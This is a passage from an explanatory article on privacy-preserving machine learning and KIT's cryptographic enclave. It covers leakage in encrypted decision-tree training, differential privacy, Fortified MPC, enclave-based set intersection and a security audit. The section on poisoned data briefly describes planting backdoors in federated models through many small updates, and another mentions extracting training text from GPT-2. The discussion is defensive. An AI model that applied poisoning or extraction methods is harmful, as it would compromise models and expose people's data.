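The severity of the leakage depends on the data. In Dörre's measurements, 16% of the bits leaked for 1,000 random 64-bit numbers and 93.6% for 256 random 8-bit numbers. The method would protect precise locations much better than ages, because almost every age occurs among several hundred patients, so the order nearly reveals the ages. Dörre cites an attack by Grubbs and colleagues that recovered 98% of the first names in a database encrypted with an earlier scheme that leaks the same information. B can also learn more by choosing its own records cleverly, as in a guessing game where each answer is "higher" or "lower". For evenly distributed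 values, 1,024 such records reveal on average up to 12 further bits of each of A's values.

Running B's part inside a secure enclave can reduce the leakage. Dörre distinguishes three levels of protection, depending on how well the enclave holds. The table compares his protocol with ordinary, unencrypted training in the same enclave, with a sorting method that hides as much as possible:

| Condition of the enclave | Leakage with encrypted values | Leakage with ordinary training |
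|---|---|---|
| Fully secure | None | None |
| Memory access patterns visible | Order of the values | Order of the values |
| Everything visible except the attestation keys | Order and first differing bits | All training data |

In the worst of these cases, A is no worse off than it would be without an enclave, and attestation still proves that B ran the agreed program. If the attestation keys leak too, the enclave adds nothing. This is a sensible way to use partly trusted hardware, because a broken enclave doesn't by itself expose the patients' records.

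Training on 8,192 records, split equally between the parties, took 20.1 seconds. Adding the 50-millisecond delay that slowed the protocol of Hamada and colleagues to 80 minutes raised this only to 20.2 seconds. The dissertation gives 11 attributes in the text but 7 in the table of results. Since the time grows roughly with the number of attributes, 11 would mean about 32 seconds, still far less than 80 minutes. Training on 714 passengers of the Titanic took 5 seconds. Training on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, with 784 attributes each, took about three and a half minutes and 650 megabytes of traffic. The tree is exactly as accurate as one trained without encryption.

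This method doesn't work for neural networks, or even for gradient-boosted trees, a popular and more accurate variant, because training them requires arithmetic on the values and order-revealing encryption supports only comparisons.

### What the result gives away

Even a protocol that leaks nothing else reveals its result, so hospitals B and C could subtract their combined 37 cases from the total of 49 and learn that A had 12.

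A trained model contains much more information than a sum. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists extracting sensitive data from trained models as a known attack. In 2021, for example, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, some with names and phone numbers. The decision-tree protocol is an even clearer example, because the thresholds in the tree are values from the training records. When A decrypts the tree, some of the numbers it reads may be measurements of B's patients. This is consistent with the proof, because A is supposed to get the tree.

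Differential privacy addresses this problem by adding randomness to the result. A randomised computation *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

One person's data may make any result at most *e*^ε times as likely. This factor is about 2.7 with ε = 1 and about 2,981 with ε = 8. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 50% chance that Anna's record was in the training data. After seeing the model, the insurer can be at most 73% sure with ε = 1, but up to 99.97% sure with ε = 8. These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. But anyone who relies on real attacks being weaker with ε = 8 is relying mostly on an empirical defence, despite the formal proof.

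One patient changes the three hospitals' total by at most 1, so adding random noise with an average size of about 1 would be enough for ε = 1. The hospitals would have to generate this noise jointly inside the protocol, because anyone who knew it could subtract it. They might then announce 50 instead of 49. This protects each patient but not hospital A's count, because B and C can together subtract their own 37 cases from 50 and get 13, close to the true 12. Protecting all 12 of A's cases to the same degree as a single patient would take about 12 times as much noise.

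Repetition weakens the guarantee because the values of ε add up. For a patient included in eight monthly counts with ε = 1 each, the total is ε = 8. This running total is the "privacy budget", and Müller-Quade and Houdeau warned that real products easily exceed it. They praised the "elegant mathematical guarantees" of differential privacy but thought it reliably improved legal certainty and scalability only in limited cases. It works badly for small data sets, where the noise hides the signal. In one of their scenarios, a device that stimulates the body to improve vital functions mistakes a top athlete doing interval training for an older woman with an irregular heartbeat, and the wrong stimulation may harm the athlete.

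### Poisoned data in a correct computation

MPC cannot stop a hospital from lying about its count, and it also cannot stop a data owner from supplying poisoned records. It follows the training procedure on those records as it would on any others. Jiang notes that the usual security definition for MPC does not cover whether inputs are valid. Secrecy also makes poisoning harder to notice, because nobody can inspect the other parties' data.

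Jiang, Maryam Zarezadeh, Tianxiang Dai and Stefan Köpsell designed a protocol for federated learning in which the participants share their model updates between two servers. The servers jointly test, without seeing the updates, whether each one is small enough that no single participant can pull the model far in one direction.

A large update could still pass this test as a tiny one, because the test measures an update's size by summing the squares of its entries, and shared numbers wrap around. Modulo 100, for example, an entry of 10 has the square 100, which counts as 0. The servers therefore also limit each entry separately.

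The security proof covers the protocol, including the servers' calculations, but not whether limiting the size of updates prevents poisoning. An attacker can still try to plant a backdoor through many small updates that all pass the test. Jiang treats better defences against poisoning as a separate research problem.

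## The cryptographic enclave built at Karlsruhe

Secure enclaves are much faster than MPC because the processor inside them works on unencrypted data. According to *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, many workloads take 1.2 to 2 times as long in an enclave as outside it. The article also cites a 2021 estimate that training a moderately large image classifier with MPC could take years.

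The disadvantage of enclaves is that they require a lot of trust. As Dörre explains in his dissertation, users have to assume that nobody can break any of a manufacturer's enclaves. If an attacker extracts the attestation key from a single device anywhere, an ordinary computer can pass for a genuine enclave, and a hospital will send it patients' records. Attackers could once extract such keys from Intel's SGX enclaves through flaws that Intel has since patched.

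Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as a program's running time or the order in which it reads memory. In Dörre's example, a program takes one second if the secret input is 0 and a minute if it is 1, so anyone who waits for the result learns the secret. Programmers can prevent many such leaks by making memory accesses independent of the data. According to the *Communications* article, this increases overhead by anywhere from almost nothing to tenfold.

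The Karlsruhe group treats trust in hardware as a matter of degree. Dörre describes trust as a resource that designers can trade for speed. His decision-tree protocol follows this idea, since its leakage depends on how well the enclave resists attack. Müller-Quade did not co-write that work, but he did co-write the papers on Fortified MPC and private set intersection, which apply the idea in different ways.

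### Computers that go offline

A remote attacker can break into a computer only while the computer can receive messages. Broadnax, Koch and colleagues built a protocol on this observation in *Fortified Multi-Party Computation* (2021). They had already presented the approach in *Fortified Universal Composability* (2018).

In the three hospitals' addition, A split its count of 12 into the shares 45, 80 and 87. An attacker who takes over A's computer at that moment sees all three shares and learns the count. The fortified protocol closes this gap as follows:

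1. Once A's computer has received the count, it disconnects itself with a physical switch.
2. While offline, it splits the count and signs the shares. It sends B's and C's shares out through a data diode to a small encryption device, which encrypts them and passes them on. The device also fetches the other hospitals' public keys, because the computer cannot receive anything.
3. The computer erases the signing key and all shares except its own, and only then goes online.
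4. The hospitals compute with the shares. The result stays encrypted until it reaches another small device at each hospital, which checks, decrypts and displays it.

An attacker who breaks in during the fourth step finds only the 45. The attacker can no longer change A's count, because the signing key is gone. To learn or alter the inputs and results, the attacker would have to take over all three hospitals' computers. The attacker can still block the result.

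This protection does not cover physical tampering with A's devices or malware that arrives through the connection that delivers the count. It also assumes that nobody can hack the small devices remotely. The authors consider this plausible because each device does so little that one could formally verify it, whereas a commercial enclave has a large and partly secret code base. If the assumption is wrong, some of their protocols still offer roughly the security of ordinary MPC against attackers who break in partway through.

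### Finding common patients with leaky enclaves

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which entries their lists share without learning anything else about each other's lists. Hospitals may need this before they train a model on different data about the same patients. In *Practically Efficient Private Set Intersection From Trusted Hardware with Side-Channels*, Dörre, Mechler and Müller-Quade (2023) gave each party an enclave but assumed that it leaks almost everything to its owner. Only attestation and a few simple operations, such as encryption and key exchange, have to remain secure. Dörre, who credits himself with the core idea, argues that this assumes little more than attestation does, since attestation already depends on the enclave handling a secret key safely.

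Suppose hospital A wants to know which of its patients hospital B has also treated. A and B agree on two keys, *k*₁ and *k*₃. Their enclaves agree on another key, *k*₂, which B may read but A may not. The encryption always turns the same entry into the same ciphertext, so equal entries remain recognisable.

1. A encrypts its list with *k*₁ and gives it to its own enclave. The enclave confirms to B that A can no longer change the list.
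2. B encrypts its list with *k*₁, then *k*₂, then *k*₃, and sorts the ciphertexts. Its enclave chooses a random hash function, shortens each ciphertext to a fingerprint and signs the result, which B sends to A.
3. A's enclave adds *k*₂ to A's list and returns it. A adds *k*₃, computes the fingerprints and looks for matches.

A cannot test other names against B's fingerprints afterwards, because it would need *k*₂, and its enclave applies that key only once, to the list A has already submitted. The enclaves never receive *k*₁, so if both hospitals are honest, the manufacturer could learn only how long the lists are, not who is on them, even if the enclaves sent it all their data. The protocol cannot stop A from submitting every possible entry, such as all telephone numbers, which would reveal B's whole list. The paper proposes limiting the size of the input.

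Dörre measured 7.3 seconds for the Karlsruhe protocol on two lists of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) entries each, including 2 seconds of fixed preparation. A leading MPC protocol co-written by Peter Rindal took 10.7 seconds on the same machine, although Rindal and his co-authors had reported about 8 seconds on their own. The comparison slightly disadvantages the Karlsruhe protocol, which ran with a simulated network delay while the other passed messages through memory. The Karlsruhe protocol took 8.1 seconds when the connection was also limited to one gigabit per second. It sent about 64 bits per entry, compared with 300 for the other protocol.

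The speed gain is modest, but the security does not depend on a perfect enclave. KIT's *Hardware-based Cryptography* calls the protocol the "(then) world's fastest" and names it as the starting point for the cryptographic enclave, which KIT developed with IBM.

Dörre also describes a system that requires even less trust in the hardware, for people who do not fully trust their own computer. Two machines, possibly from different manufacturers, carry out the same computation, and a simple trusted device releases the output only if the results match. In his test, video encoding fell from 6.77 to 0.20 frames per second, almost entirely because the system has to imitate the processor in software. A slowdown of that size would rule out most machine learning.

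### One job in the data centre room

The cryptographic enclave extends protection from parts of a chip to a whole data centre room. According to KASTEL, it combines cryptography with established enclaves such as Intel SGX, and even the KIT staff who run it need not be trusted. The server has a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that records which software has started and can sign that record. Heiderich, Pirker and colleagues (2026), in *Cure53 Security Assessment of KIT KASTEL Enclave Flow & Config*, outline how it handles a job. Together with the usual workings of a TPM, their account gives roughly this sequence:

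1. When the server starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. The TPM adds each hash to a running value.
2. The client, for example a hospital, requests an attestation. The TPM signs the running value, and the client compares it with the value it expects.
3. If they match, the client agrees on a key with the server. It then sends its encrypted data and a virtual machine image, a file containing the program together with the operating system it needs.
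4. The server decrypts the files. A hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines in isolation, starts the image, and the program computes on the unencrypted data.
5. The server encrypts the result and returns it.

In symbols, the TPM updates its running value *v* to

*v*′ = H(*v* ‖ H(*component*)),

where H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Changing one line of the software changes its hash and every later value. The TPM has no command for setting *v* to a chosen value, so an operator who installs modified software cannot make it look like the original.

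The client needs to know what the software should be in order to know which hash to expect. This is one reason for the open architecture, since outsiders can examine an open design for hidden access. The auditors also confirmed that much of the system builds reproducibly, so the same source code always yields an identical program. Anyone with the source code can therefore calculate the right hash instead of trusting KIT to provide it.

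Attestation alone does not stop an operator with a key to the room from opening the server and trying to read its memory. The cameras address this kind of attack. The data diodes probably serve the same purpose as in Fortified MPC, where they let data out without giving an attacker a way in. They could, for example, carry camera recordings out of the room. Cure53, the Berlin security company that did the audit, lists both as defences and says the designers also considered attacks by the operator.

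The design may also reduce the damage from a single broken device. One stated goal is that clients can identify the cryptographic enclave. If that means they can distinguish this particular room from all other machines, a key stolen from a processor elsewhere could not be used to impersonate it.

### What a client still has to trust

KASTEL describes the assumptions behind the enclave as "very plausible". Cure53 checked the design against a written list of goals and assumptions, but its published summary does not reproduce that list. The sequence above implies at least the following:

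- The processor and the TPM record the software correctly, and nobody extracts the TPM's signing key.
- The kernel and the hypervisor have no exploitable flaws.
- Nobody can reach the hardware without the cameras detecting it, and someone other than the operator can check the recordings. If the operator alone controlled the cameras, they would offer little protection against him.
- The encryption is secure, and the software uses it correctly.
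- The client's own computer is secure. Broadnax and colleagues point out that an enclave protects the computation but not the inputs before they arrive or the results after they leave.
- The client's program doesn't reveal secrets through its result.

KASTEL wants to use components made in the EU and certified by the BSI, but the server software includes tboot, a boot program that relies on a feature of Intel's processors. Clients therefore probably still have to trust an American manufacturer, though perhaps for fewer functions than in a purely commercial enclave.

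KIT also promises "provable security guarantees". Fortified MPC and the set intersection protocol both have published proofs, but KIT does not appear to have published one for the room as a whole. Such a proof would need a formal model of locks, cameras and people, which is much harder to create than a model of three hospitals exchanging numbers. Until one exists, the enclave's security depends on careful engineering as well as proven components.

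### Medical images and SAP's cloud

In the joint project SECAIMED, KIT is working with the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) to use the enclave for medical AI. The partners have extended Kaapana, DKFZ's platform for analysing medical images, so that it can send computations to the enclave without users changing how they work. KIT's *SECAIMED* calls this a prototype and a first milestone. KIT reports that Jeremias Mechler used this platform in October 2026 for his live demonstration to a visiting representative of the Helmholtz Association, the research organisation to which KIT and DKFZ belong. The demonstration shows that the connection works, but the system is still some way from routine use in hospitals.

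One intended use is for an institution to test another institution's model on data from its own patients. The model and the data may both be confidential, and with the enclave the institutions would not have to show them to each other.

KASTEL prefers the enclave to federated learning for several reasons besides security and legal concerns. Merging updates takes time, added noise can make the model worse, and researchers may have to change the model or the experiment to fit the method. KASTEL criticizes commercial enclaves less specifically, grouping them with other methods that reduce usefulness, cannot handle demanding workloads or fail to address the security risks adequately. It also says that existing methods rarely document where training data came from, although researchers need this information for reproducibility and may have to prove it under the EU's AI Act. SECAIMED therefore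 aims to record the data and models used in each computation.

Müller-Quade's 2023 white paper was more favourable to federated learning. A disadvantage of the enclave is that it puts many hospitals' records in one place. In federated learning, an attacker who hacks one hospital gets that hospital's records and whatever the model updates reveal about the others. An attacker who broke into the enclave during a joint training run might get every hospital's records. The enclave is the better choice only if it is much harder to break into than an average hospital. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured it.

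There also appear to be no published measurements supporting the claim of "near-native speed". The claim is believable because the program runs on unencrypted data, and encryption and attestation add little time to a training run that lasts for days. But the speed also depends on how well the virtual machine can use graphics processors, which do most of the computation in modern AI. Timing the same training run inside and outside the enclave would show whether the claim is true.

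The enclave's legal compliance is not settled either. KASTEL calls the enclave "legally compliant" on its page about its partnership with SAP, but writes in its description of SECAIMED that the project still has to evaluate this. Legal scholars at KIT are part of the project.

The work with SAP aims at a wider market. KASTEL says that the partners want to build techniques from the enclave into SAP Sovereign Cloud and are working on a demanding use case supplied by SAP. SAP and the certification company TÜV Nord are also writing an inspection catalogue for the German federal government's data centres, and it is to include lessons from the enclave. SAP's customers would get some of the techniques, but perhaps not the full protection of the Karlsruhe room.

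### What the auditors found

Cure53 examined the enclave in February 2026. Five consultants had a total of 18 working days, with access to the source code, the documentation and the running system. They reported 16 findings, classed three as vulnerabilities, and found nothing exploitable within the agreed scope. They praised the separation of access rights and the small amount of code, and found no flaws in KIT's changes to the kernel and tboot.

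Two of the vulnerabilities would let an attacker block the service, for example by submitting a job that never ends. KIT had not made availability a goal and plans to deal with these two in a later version. The third, which Heiderich and colleagues rated high in severity, was nonce reuse when the system encrypted large messages. KIT's team found it independently at about the same time and fixed it.

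A nonce is a number that an encryption program must use only once with the same key. The other findings indicate that the enclave used AES-GCM, a standard method that combines the data with a stream of random-looking values generated from the key and the nonce. If the nonce repeats, the stream repeats too. For example, if the program adds 81 to two secret values, 37 and 52, modulo 100, the ciphertexts are 18 and 33. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the 81 can still subtract the ciphertexts to get 15, which is also the difference between the secrets. If the eavesdropper knows the 37 because it comes from a standard file header, they can work out the 52. Repeated nonces in AES-GCM can also let an attacker forge messages.

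Cure53 does not explain how the reuse arose, but one known cause is encrypting too much data as a single message. AES-GCM numbers the blocks of a message with a 32-bit counter, so a program that encrypts more than about 69 gigabytes as one message will exhaust the counter and start repeating the stream. Collections of medical images can easily be that large.

The flaw concerned the enclave's main purpose, keeping data confidential, but the cryptographic code was formally outside the audit's scope. The auditors therefore wrote that the design met the confidentiality goal but the implementation did not fully meet it. As with hospital A's reused random numbers, the security proof for AES-GCM was still valid but did not apply to what the program was doing.

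By Müller-Quade's own standard, a good audit result is limited evidence, because it shows only that these five auditors did not break in during the time they had. They checked attestation, on which nearly everything else depends, only at the architectural level. The summary mentions remote access to the system but no visit to the room, although much of the protection is physical.

Dörre and colleagues had earlier found a similar mismatch between proof and program in other researchers' work. The published software for two rival set intersection protocols stored the parties' sets as ordered lists, whereas the proofs treated them as unordered. If A's only entry is 2, and B has either 1 and 2 or 2 and 3, the result is 2 in both cases. But A can see whether B's first or second entry matched, and so learns which list B has. Sorting the entries removes the leak. It raised the faster program's running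 time from 10.7 to 11.2 seconds.
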